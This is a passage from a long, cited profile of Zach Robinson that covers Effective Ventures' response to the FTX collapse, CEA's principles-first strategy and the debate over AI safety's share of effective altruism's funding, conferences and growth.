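# Zach Robinson on effective altruism after FTX and on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

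## Zach Robinson's career and the aftermath of FTX

Zachary (Zach) Robinson has been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) since February 2024. CEA runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences and online forum and supports its local groups. He spent the previous year running the American half of CEA's parent organisation as it dealt with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. From 2023 until January 2026 he was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board of the AI company Anthropic.

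Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) says its central question is how people can do the most good with the resources they have, and estimates that it has tens of thousands of followers. Some give to global health charities, and others work on animal welfare or the risks of AI. Robinson used to work at the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which provides most of CEA's money.

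CEA has long operated without being a separate legal entity. It began as a project of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British (EV UK) and one American (EV US). They act as "fiscal sponsors", which means they employ the staff, hold the donations and sign the contracts of projects that are not themselves registered charities. EV itself was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism until around 2022.

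### From consulting to Open Philanthropy

In *Zachary Robinson*, a short autobiographical page on the movement's website, Robinson describes growing up in Omaha, Nebraska, where his race, religion and sexual orientation set him apart from most of the people around him. He says this led him to question early on why anyone should care more about people who happen to live nearby. He became a vegetarian at eleven. He first worked as a management consultant at Bain, where he found he had little desire to make rich companies richer. He then moved to a start-up, Ivy Research Council, as director of product and strategy.

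A college friend then suggested a research job at Open Philanthropy. Robinson did not think of himself as a researcher and knew nothing about global health, but he was hired to find new problems for the funder to work on. One was air pollution in South Asia, which affects more than a billion people and attracts little philanthropy. He rose to chief of staff. According to *Zachary Robinson*, his staff biography at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he managed communications and grantmaking teams in that role and wrote policies to help the organisation grow.

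### Why EV needed chief executives

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Effective Ventures (EV) had taken money from FTX and its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, and was counting on millions more. EV trustee Nick Beckstead ran the foundation, and another trustee, the philosopher Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. Both withdrew from EV's decisions about FTX.

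EV was poorly prepared for FTX's collapse. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), his account of the period, Robinson explains that EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two small projects, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. By November 2022 it housed eleven projects and three independent researchers, with a combined budget of over $100 million. Its only in-house lawyer had started that July and covered the UK projects; EV US had none. Some projects had already spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid, so in practice they were using general EV funds that nobody had allotted to them.

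The projects legally belonged to just two charities, though many people in the movement thought of each project as a separate charity. A claim against one project was therefore a claim against the charity that housed it, and could reach the money of the other projects there. Before the collapse neither charity had a chief executive, and project leaders reported directly to the boards. When Effective Ventures announced Robinson's appointment in January 2023, the boards gave this structure as the reason. The charities now faced the financial and legal problems themselves, somebody had to coordinate the response across all the projects, and the volunteer trustees who had been doing so since November made poor executives. Howie Lempel, on leave from running 80,000 Hours, had been interim chief executive of EV UK since mid-November, and Robinson took the same job at EV US. By Robinson's count,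 the change cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two.

Robinson then spent surprisingly little of his time on FTX itself and most of it on the problems the crisis had exposed. EV hired a legal team and more experienced finance staff, EV US changed its auditor, and the two charities wrote down for the first time how they related to each other. Both boards turned over completely. EV also began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. The screening tool draws mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Robinson thinks only an expert financial audit would have caught FTX.

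### The settlement and the inquiry

In December 2023 Robinson announced in Effective Ventures' *EV updates* that the two charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), so EV US's share was about $22.5 million. All of the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported the settlement, so EV could promise other donors that their gifts would not go to the estate. Robinson has since written, on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, that EA institutions lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work because of the affair, and that the community had trusted too easily.

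EV had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the fraud. EV has published that conclusion but not the details, because they would expose confidences and might waive legal privilege. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion, which also leaves open whether anyone at EV should have been more suspicious. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, but he has resisted calls for a further, public investigation. He argues that an investigator would have to promise sources anonymity to learn anything new, and that findings without names or details would not restore anyone's trust. He also notes that the Mintz investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in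 legal fees.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and reported on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money. Before the crisis, however, the charity had offered no formal training on conflicts of interest, had required new trustees to disclose theirs only from October 2022, and had not kept to its own financial policies as its income grew. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing, which fairly describes the trustees' legal position but not the charity's earlier administration. Robinson says that EV had made every reform the Commission mentioned on its own initiative, but the Commission also issued formal advice after finding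 that the revised safeguarding policies could be more robust.

### Breaking up Effective Ventures

By then the boards had decided against keeping even a reformed EV. Robinson announced alongside the settlement that every project would become independent. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and the crisis had shown that their interests conflicted. Some wanted to speak publicly and often, while others had no EA branding and nothing to gain from the exposure. A large pool of money also attracts lawsuits. The trustees were working far more hours than is normal for a charity board and still had too little time for any single project. Robinson concluded that somebody should start afresh instead of repairing EV, but not that fiscal sponsorship itself is a bad idea.

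Giving What We Can left first among the projects below; the later dates come from Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

| Project | Work | Left EV |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledges | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | AI policy research | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Research on the transition to advanced AI | 28 February 2025 |
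| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Fellowships for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |

In November 2025, EV UK also sold Wytham Abbey, the events venue it had bought in 2022, for £6 million. It had already written down the venue's value by £8.6 million.

CEA has been the slowest project to leave EV. It announced its departure in January 2024, and Open Philanthropy made two grants towards the cost, $990,000 to EV US and $460,000 to EV UK. In April 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* set 1 July 2025 as the target date for CEA to merge with EA Funds, a grantmaking project, and for the two to leave EV together. They merged on that day but stayed inside EV. Early in 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* gave a new target of early to mid-2026. CEA's website still described it as an EV project in April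 2026, and there appears to have been no announcement since then that it has left. When a reader asked why CEA should bother to leave if it was the last project in EV, CEA answered that EV's structure requires two chief executives, while its own would need one.

Robinson kept his EV US post, with reduced duties, after he joined CEA. He said that ideally different people would hold the two jobs, but that EV had searched at length and found nobody with the right experience. He promised to disclose any conflict between the interests of EV and CEA, such as one that might arise over the terms of CEA's exit, and to recuse himself.

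### How CEA chose him

Effective Ventures announced on 28 December 2023 that Robinson would lead CEA. A search committee of Max Dalton (CEA's former head), Claire Zabel and Michelle Hutchinson had considered hundreds of candidates and used dozens of blinded work tests. The EV US board made the appointment, with the unanimous encouragement of the UK board. Robinson, then chief executive of EV US, took no part in the process.

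EA Forum commenters received his appointment warmly, with reservations about his connections. One who praised his management skills worried that hiring a former senior employee of Open Philanthropy, CEA's main funder, would make CEA less independent of it, and that a board might find it hard to remove him if he proved a bad fit. The same commenter thought his Anthropic trusteeship could make it harder for people in EA to criticise the company, but accepted that downside as worthwhile.

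### Did EV silence its staff?

That remark about Anthropic started an argument about EV's past. A forum user called Larks replied that EV had "aggressively censored its staff on important topics", and others asked for examples. All the examples given concerned FTX.

In November and December 2022, EV staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. From February 2023 they needed it only for statements about EV's relationship with FTX or EV's legal structure, and EV later narrowed the policy again. Robinson, who arrived after the policy began and mostly deferred to colleagues on it, has said EV had the policy because lawyers repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk, because a careless sentence from one project could harm all the others, and because until the Mintz investigation ended, EV did not know what its own people had done.

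Staff remembered the review differently. One found it annoying but could not recall being stopped from saying anything. Another was stopped, spent tens of hours reworking drafts until the lawyers were satisfied, and abandoned at least one post because by then it no longer seemed useful. This person still thought the response was probably reasonable in hindsight, but said that the same treatment of a post about Anthropic would be upsetting. A third commenter defended advance review in principle, arguing that no lawyer can give blanket approval to everything an employee might write. The commenter conceded that individual rulings may have been too strict and that legal privilege would probably keep the reasons secret permanently.

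Larks, who did not claim that the restrictions were unjustified, wrote that censorship can be right, as in wartime, but still does harm. In his view, EA had lost the voices of some of its best-informed members when it most needed them, and junior staff had probably lost the most, because they could least easily justify a lawyer's time. Robinson's account ten months later supports much of this. He wrote that the policy "seriously worsened community sense-making" and damaged trust in prominent figures. MacAskill had tried numerous times to publish something, but EV's lawyers had strongly advised against allowing it. Robinson and his colleagues had suspected all along that the rules were too strict. When they questioned the lawyers, they often found that the advice was too broad, but they seldom had time to do so. He also regretted not explaining the policy publicly. He remained "very unsure"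 whether EV should have adopted it at all, because it may have spared people lawsuits they did not deserve.

The complaint holds for FTX, because the review did keep some people quiet, which had real downsides. Nobody in the exchange gave an example involving any other subject.

### Expertise and shared values

Robinson's lesson from EV about whom to hire drew the sharpest disagreement. He had come to EA from consulting and already thought that EA organisations undervalued training and professional experience. EV persuaded him that they ranked "intelligence" and "value alignment", meaning commitment to EA's aims, much too far above these. He thought the right balance depended on the job. A researcher who decides which causes a foundation should fund has to share its values, because the answer depends on them. An accountant doesn't need to share them, and someone with years of practice will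 do the bookkeeping better than a clever generalist who works it out from first principles. Law falls between the two, so Robinson advises employing an in-house lawyer who understands the mission and can question what outside specialists recommend. EV's boards also came to give more weight to operational experience in new trustees, and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA.

Ben West, who had led CEA in the months before Robinson, replied that he used to believe this too. He had made a spreadsheet to argue for hiring more outsiders, listing every major problem he knew of at EV and whether experts from outside EA had helped. The result was "pretty equivocal", with outsiders having done better in some cases and insiders in about as many. A second commenter had tried the same exercise and got similarly mixed results.

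Robinson conceded that in some cases shared values and general intelligence matter most, but he still wanted expertise to count for more at the margin because EV and many other EA organisations leaned so far the other way. The difficulty, he wrote, is "to figure out which situations are which in advance."

West's tally is less damaging than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, experts brought in after insiders have built an organisation's systems start at a disadvantage, so their record in a crisis is weak evidence of what they would have achieved by arriving earlier. West also did not publish the spreadsheet in his reply, so readers could not judge how he had scored each case. The public information about EV fits Robinson's division of jobs fairly well. The Charity Commission's criticisms of its finances concern work that experienced accountants do routinely. Well-qualified outside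 lawyers gave the over-broad advice on public statements when EV had few people of its own who could argue with them.

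## Should effective altruism centre on AI safety?

Robinson ranks AI well above the other existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but he does not want CEA to become an AI organisation. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, published six months after he took over, Robinson (2024) committed CEA to promoting EA's general principles above any one cause. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", which is the work of preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophes. He does not equate EA with effective giving either, or with longtermism, the idea that improving the far future should be a moral priority.

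The board of the Centre for Effective Altruism was open to other strategies while looking for a chief executive. The Centre has since said that under Robinson it chose not to wind down, break up, change its name or turn into "an AI org".

### The case for principles first

Robinson names four core principles. *Impartiality* means people should use what they set aside for helping others to help those who need it most, including those very different from them or far away. In practice this often means people in poor countries, animals and future generations. *Scope sensitivity* means caring about numbers, so a project that saves a thousand lives counts for far more than one that saves ten. People with a *scout mindset* try to find out what is true and notice their own biases, instead of defending what they already think. *Recognition of tradeoffs* means accepting that time and money are limited,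 so anyone who wants to improve the world has to set priorities.

Robinson argues that campaigns for a single cause would never reach people who begin by asking how to do more good with their careers or donations. A community that shares a method can also change direction when the world changes. He thinks this is how EA came to work early on pandemics and AI safety, and he expects a movement devoted only to AI safety to cope worse with later problems, such as whether digital minds can suffer.

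Bringing causes together also lets ideas pass between them. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on pressing companies to adopt voluntary standards. Robinson doubts that the two groups would have worked together without EA. He also thinks people are more willing to reconsider their priorities when they meet others who share their values but work on something else. He cites the 2019 EA Survey, in which 42% of respondents had changed causes since joining, and infers that thousands of people have probably done so. The survey doesn't show why they changed. Good arguments could explain the figure, but so could a supply of well-funded jobs in one cause, a complication Robinson has acknowledged.

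He concedes to the other side that there is merit in criticisms of EA's lack of diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest. He also accepts that in a closely connected community, a scandal in AI safety can discredit animal campaigners who had nothing to do with it, and that the urge to do the most good can drive people to overwork. And he grants that some causes may matter so much more than others that people should specialise in them.

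Robinson still thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, but he is not confident that general recruitment is much better or much worse than recruitment for particular causes. He concludes that both should exist and that CEA should do the general kind. He gives little reason for choosing CEA beyond its long history of general recruitment and its existing staff and programmes. Still, his claim is modest, and much easier to defend than the idea that nobody in EA should specialise.

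### How Robinson changed his mind about AI

A friend tried for years to interest Robinson in AI safety without mentioning EA, but failed. Robinson saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros" who cared more about theoretical dangers close to home than about the suffering of poor people and caged animals. The friend then steered him to Open Philanthropy, where he managed grants for human health and farm animal welfare.

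He also spent many hours there talking with people who worried about AI. They shared his principles, and many were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor, so he could no longer dismiss them as engineers hoping to get rich. He now gives AI "significantly more" priority than other existential risks. He suspects many people would disagree with his weightings, and he is still unsure how to compare causes.

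Robinson treats this as evidence for his policy because a community built on principles eventually persuaded him after an appeal to the cause itself had failed. He accepts that other people may have the opposite experience. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached a similar view differently. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls being sceptical about AI risk while he worked on global health, and says he changed his mind because AI progress repeatedly failed to slow down as he had expected. As that progress becomes more obvious, AI safety may depend less on EA to win over people like Robinson.

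His story also supports only part of the policy. It shows that EA can bring a sceptic to AI safety, which would please someone who cared only about AI, but it does not show that the same community serves global health or animal welfare equally well.

### What CEA promotes in practice

Robinson says CEA should be principles-first but not "principles *only*", because people eventually have to work on something. CEA therefore has to decide which causes to feature. Robinson has published figures for the main stages of its 2023 EA Global conferences, where a third of the content covered subjects common to all causes, such as how to choose between them. He also said how the remaining two-thirds was divided, so shares of the total can be calculated.

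| Main-stage content, 2023 | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all causes | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |

Existential risk took up more of the programme than the principles did, and nearly twice as much as global health and animal welfare combined. Not all of the existential risk content was about AI, and the meetups and workshops away from the main stages leaned more towards general subjects. The introductory course was weighted similarly. Its first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare, and the next three covered longtermism, AI risk and the claim that this may be the most important century in history. The last part returned to general questions and less common causes.

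CEA does not appear to have published comparable percentages for later conferences. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) mentions a panel on insect farming and a talk on digital consciousness, so the programme was still varied, but these examples are little evidence of the balance between causes. Robinson said in 2024 that he expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention, although he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

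### The influence of CEA's main funder

Robinson attributes the tilt to the views of CEA's staff, its funders and people who have thought hard about which causes matter most. In an informal 2023 survey, staff picked existential risk as a priority more often than anything else. Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which focuses on dangers from new technology. Robinson wrote that he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also has to show progress on the measures its funders care about to get further grants.

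A commenter on the forum of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pointed out that the work CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there, and that the staff's views then affect which experts they trust. Robinson worries about a similar loop at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people in senior EA roles. If attendees say in surveys that they favour work on existential risk, CEA may invite more people who do that work, and the next survey will show even more support for it. Agreement between staff, experts and funders is therefore weaker evidence for putting AI first than it seems.

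The clearest example of the funder's influence is the 2024 EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area, which CEA devoted to global catastrophic risks. CEA said it chose this theme because of its funder's priorities, its own wish to experiment and the kind of people who usually attend events there. The 2025 conference in the same area had no such theme.

Critics on the forum compared CEA to an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology, hires cardiologists and steers students towards the field. Such a centre might do excellent work, but its name would mislead people. The commenter who described the effect on staff wanted CEA to tell newcomers early when its emphasis is due to practical reasons such as funding. The same commenter wanted funders to stop judging community organisers by the causes their members choose. This second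 proposal is a good test of the principles-first policy, because an organiser whose funding depends on producing AI safety workers cannot easily follow it.

Robinson wants the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to have more varied funding. Its merger with EA Funds helps in one way, since the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. But CEA plans for its new fundraisers to raise money for other projects through EA Funds, not for its own running costs, which were $21.8 million that year. Even if they succeed, CEA could remain as dependent on its current funders as it is now.

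### The case for specialising

80,000 Hours started from much the same principles but chose a different strategy. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and saw a limited period in which to influence the technology before laws and norms settled. It did not have enough researchers and writers to cover AI well, and every article on another subject would take them away from that work.

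Events have since strengthened this argument. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, EA's largest funder, wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that people who took the early arrival of powerful AI seriously were "looking increasingly correct". If the next few years matter most, the benefits of the adaptability that Robinson values may come too late.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and less to build the EA community, leaving both more neglected. It called the change a bet that might fail. One critic complained that the charity was in effect declaring the comparison of causes finished. Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that people and organisations have always needed a more immediate goal to aim at on the way to doing good. That is fair, since comparing causes has little point if nobody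 may act on the result. But an organisation that stops studying the alternatives may be slow to notice if it has chosen badly.

CEA's chief of staff said that 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice, though CEA might disagree on some particulars, and that CEA might fill some of the gaps. The two strategies are more compatible than they first appear. 80,000 Hours named CEA as one of the organisations that would carry on building the wider community. Its own departure from that work makes a general organisation more useful, so it would now be a greater loss if CEA drifted towards AI as well.

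### Whose priorities should count?

Another option is for CEA to follow the priorities of the community as a whole, for example through surveys, but Robinson rejects this. He argues that members have not all thought equally hard about the question. He also sees the community as CEA's "team, not its customers", because CEA exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy its members.

Several forum commenters thought this got the relationship wrong. They argued that nearly all of CEA's programmes serve EA's members. CEA may run them for the sake of the wider world, but the members are still like customers, just as the people a business serves are its customers even though its aim is profit. A founder of the EA Global series added that CEA's influence comes largely from the people who let it coordinate them. The founder said CEA took over the main annual conference because the previous organisers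 agreed that there should be a central one, so it owes the community some say.

Others defended Robinson. One noted that CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not for effective altruists. Another argued that CEA may reasonably choose its own conference speakers, because anyone who dislikes a conference can organise another. But a university can seldom support two rival EA groups, the commenter added, so whoever supports the only one has a stronger duty to consider what its members want.

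That distinction is more useful than the choice between team and customers. Robinson also softened his position when a reader pressed him. He said the community's views should probably count as one piece of evidence among many, with more weight on the views of people who have thought more about the question. He still worried that CEA's own choices shape those views.

### Are the principles too vague?

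One commenter said that the four principles gave no idea what CEA would do. They argued that everyone faces tradeoffs whether or not they recognise them, and that scope sensitivity seemed to be part of impartiality already. They also wanted transparency on the list, since EA began by demanding it of charities. Robinson replied that the principles describe what the community believes, and that transparency is part of how an organisation acts on those beliefs. A defender added that the principles summarise a large body of more detailed writing, so a short list would inevitably seem insubstantial.

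The principles do rule some things out. Someone who gives only to local charities out of loyalty to neighbours is not being impartial, and a campaigner who ignores evidence against a favourite project lacks a scout mindset. But the principles do not settle how CEA should divide its attention between malaria and AI. 80,000 Hours cited impartiality, scope sensitivity and open truth-seeking when it narrowed its work to AI, while Robinson appeals to nearly the same list to keep CEA broad. They differ mostly because of their beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and what each organisation does well. The vagueness charge is therefore a fair complaint about CEA, because although members can use its principles to think about priorities, outsiders cannot use them to check whether 43% is the right share for existential risk.

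### Where EA's money goes

Robinson repeated to the news agency AFP in November 2026 that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", though he agreed that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. As evidence, he said that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". eNCA published AFP's report as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

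The best public estimates support him up to 2025. Moore (2026) collected figures from dozens of organisations for Giving What We Can and divided them roughly by cause in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, makes a large difference to the total.

| Source of money, 2025 | Total | To global health | To catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
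| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $1 billion | 35% | 50% |
| GiveWell, excluding Coefficient's money | $490 million | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 40% | 20% |
| All | $2 billion | 50% | 30% |

Global health therefore received about $1 billion and catastrophic risks about $600 million, part of which went to AI. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Even if every catastrophic-risk dollar from other donors had gone to AI, AI's total would be around $450 million, less than half of what global health received. Several funders, including one that specialises in AI safety, did not share their figures, but their AI grants would have to be very large to close the gap.

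Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives a very different picture because it looks only at Coefficient Giving. Of roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, it counts nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health. Its data come from the *EA Grants Database*, which covers only what funders publish, and Coefficient says it directed over $1 billion that year. The global health figure looks too low. Moore's estimate implies about $350 million, and Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals together. Missing grants and narrower categories may explain the gap. Jacobin is still right that EA's largest funder gives more to catastrophic risks than to global health.

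The disagreement depends mostly on whether GiveWell's donors belong to EA. Without their donations, catastrophic risks received slightly more than global health in 2025, about $600 million against $550 million. Robinson can reasonably count these donors because they follow EA's approach to giving, but someone can buy malaria nets through GiveWell without having heard of EA. Coefficient's grants are a better guide to what EA's own institutions have the money to do. They are also closer to the mix of topics at CEA's conferences, where global health made up 14% of the main-stage content in 2023.

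His claim is much harder to defend for 2026. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety during the year, and committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Global health funding has also grown quickly. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving raised that allocation from $175 million, but called the increase "a one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast total grants of around $1 billion or more, including Coefficient's money. Global health may still receive more than AI safety in 2026 once other donors' gifts are added, but probably not by the wide margin Robinson described.

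Jacobin also argues that AI safety no longer passes EA's own tests, which favour problems that are neglected and tractable as well as important. It points out that Anthropic's stock market flotation valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and says that nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. The first point confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. A boom in investment in building AI could leave safety more neglected by comparison. The second point is more serious. Berger answers that better models have made safety experiments easier, so that by early 2025 the main shortages were of funding and people, not useful lines of research. That is a reason to expect progress, but it is not the plan that Jacobin says is missing.

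## Growth, reputation and trust after FTX

After settling in 2024 what CEA should promote, Robinson turned to getting more people to listen. In March 2025, he and Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, published CEA's plan for 2025 and 2026 in *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025). They thought EA had spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch". In their view, it had survived FTX, but nobody had made a concerted effort to recruit since, critics had defined the movement because it seldom spoke up for itself, and too many projects relied on one funder.

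They use "stewardship" to mean that CEA should take responsibility for such shared problems without claiming to own the movement. CEA had previously mostly just run its programmes. Its staff were now to stop assuming that somebody else would act, and to accept some friction with other people in EA. Anyone could still compete with CEA by running a better forum or conference.

The plan aims to grow the community, improve EA's reputation, find a wider range of donors, and strengthen CEA, partly by leaving EV. Growth comes first. Robinson argues that more people using EA's principles will do more good, and that funders and possible recruits would see a growing movement as a sign that EA has recovered. The other three aims are meant to make the growth last.

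CEA had set growth aside in 2024. It cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, partly by running cheaper conferences, and hired over 20 people after starting the year with 34 staff. Many programmes lost only a few participants despite the cuts, which encouraged Robinson to think that a real effort to grow would succeed. Incomplete data also suggested to him that EA was still larger than in 2021, before FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame made it grow.

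### What grew in 2025

CEA aimed to increase the number of people at each level of engagement by 7.5–10% in 2025, and reported growth of 20–25%. The levels range from people curious about EA to people who already put it into practice in their work.

| Level | Examples of who counts | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Reads three pages of the main website, or clicks a newsletter link | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
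| Regularly involved | Finishes a course, or attends a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Starting to act | Attends EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Contributing | Recently used CEA's programmes and now has a job CEA considers high-impact | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

These groups overlap because CEA counts people at each level in the levels below it too. The first row depends heavily on website visitors. The number who read at least three pages rose by about 9,000, while the whole level grew by about 11,000. CEA redesigned the site that year, so easier navigation may explain part of the rise.

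Conference attendance is better evidence, since it takes more effort than reading a website. EA Global drew 2,943 people, up 28%, and CEA says it did not lower its admissions standards. On the forum, however, the number of people who logged in rose by only 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798.

CEA lost access to the data for the top level in November, so its 20% figure for that level is an extrapolation. It also reported 20% growth for regional conferences, but its own counts rose from 2,866 to 3,238, an increase of 13%.

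The results still show that CEA can attract people again, and it did so while raising like-for-like spending by only 0.4%. But CEA was comparing 2025 with a year in which it had chosen not to pursue growth, after two years of moderate decline. The count also leaves out people who give or work according to EA's principles without using CEA's programmes, and gives little indication of whether those who do use them reason well, trust the movement's leaders or help anybody. When a reader asked CEA to measure changed careers and extra donations, its head of evaluation, a month into the job, replied that this was a top priority.

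The estimated value of donation pledges made at CEA's conferences depends heavily on the method used. The conferences produced 203 pledges in the last three quarters of 2024, which Giving What We Can expected to bring in $9.8 million over the donors' lifetimes. The 2025 conferences produced 356, including short trial pledges, but CEA valued them at $2.6 million, counting only money that people would not otherwise have given to effective charities.

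CEA aimed to grow 10–15% in 2026, deliberately less than it had just achieved, so it could spend the year preparing for much faster growth from 2027. It does not appear to have published results yet. In an AFP report carried by eNCA in November, Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at October's EA Global in New York.

### Reputation has been harder to improve

CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, planned to have seven by the end of the year and finished with three. It made five hires, but three people left. CEA says the damage to EA's reputation made some candidates nervous. Robinson had already admitted to important mistakes in hiring for the team in 2024.

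Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities from February to April 2025 found that people who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year earlier. CEA does not claim credit for this, and its strategy is unlikely to be the cause because CEA published it halfway through the survey period.

CEA saw more change inside the movement, where it thinks morale has risen and people have become more willing to defend EA in public. One of its staff wrote an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" to avoid the label. A job candidate who had not wanted EA on her CV read the post, felt embarrassed and applied, though this is only one person's experience.

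### Did EA have a problem of brand or of trust?

In May 2026 a former CEA employee, who managed its grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, published a long critique of the strategy. The critic agrees that EA needs a steward and that its principles should come first, but thinks CEA has misread FTX as mainly damage to the brand. The critic argues that people were partly right to trust EA less afterwards, because its leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. Better communications can correct a misunderstanding, but an organisation that deserves distrust has to become more trustworthy by improving its governance and being more open about its failures.

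The critic also thinks that recruitment can damage the thinking EA exists to promote. While managing the grants, the critic had judged groups mainly by whether their members went on to promising jobs. Organisers often gave those members career advice, so they had a financial reason to recommend jobs CEA would recognise. It is also easier to recruit people who already accept EA's usual conclusions. People who share its principles but doubt those conclusions feel less welcome and gradually leave, and the remaining community stops asking how to do the most good because it thinks it already knows. The critic thinks CEA's stated wish for "honest and positive messaging" makes this worse, because some true things about EA are not positive.

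Much of the evidence is impressionistic, such as the habits of the critic's acquaintances and an old Twitter poll on whether EA is an ideology. But the account of the grants is first-hand, and the forum figures fit the wider worry, since CEA brought in many more newcomers in 2025 while the number of people who regularly read and wrote on the forum did not increase.

CEA sees the "EA-adjacent" label as a collective action problem, in which people benefit from EA's reputation without helping to maintain it. The critic thinks many experienced members avoid calling themselves EAs because they no longer like what EA has become. Encouragement from confident leaders should bring these people back if CEA is right, but will mostly irritate them if the critic is. Interviews with people who have drifted away would be more informative than another count of attendees.

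CEA had anticipated some of these objections. Robinson and Howie rejected growth at any cost, listed scandals and damage to EA's culture among the risks of growth, and called trust essential to stewardship. CEA's growth team tells staff to put real-world impact above numerical targets, and says it held back from advertising its job board because it was not ready. This is a good answer to the charge that CEA chases numbers blindly, but a weaker one to concerns about trust, for which CEA published no target comparable to those for participation.

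Integrity is also missing from the four principles that CEA promotes. A scout mindset requires people to be honest with themselves, but none of the four requires them to be honest with others or to keep their promises. A fraudster who intended to give away the proceeds could accept all four. Robinson could answer, as he did about transparency, that integrity concerns how organisations act on their beliefs. After FTX, that answer seems too simple, because a movement that teaches people to pursue the largest possible benefits especially needs to tell them what they may not do to achieve them.

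### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

Robinson concluded from FTX that EA had trusted people too easily and too fast, which is closer to the critic's view than his strategy suggests. In September 2026 he applied that conclusion to Manifund, a small charity that matches donors with projects, many of them in AI safety. Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm. She had gone to prison after pleading guilty to fraud and conspiracy (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*).

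In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol (2026) announced the hire on 11 September. Austin Chen runs the charity, and "Carol" is the pseudonym Ellison had used there since starting a trial on 13 July. Chen wrote that she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence, and that he believed in redemption. He added that Manifund needed talent and that she had already built a tool that found wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. He also felt indebted to FTX's Future Fund, which had helped to bring him into EA. One commenter thought most of his reasons were personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

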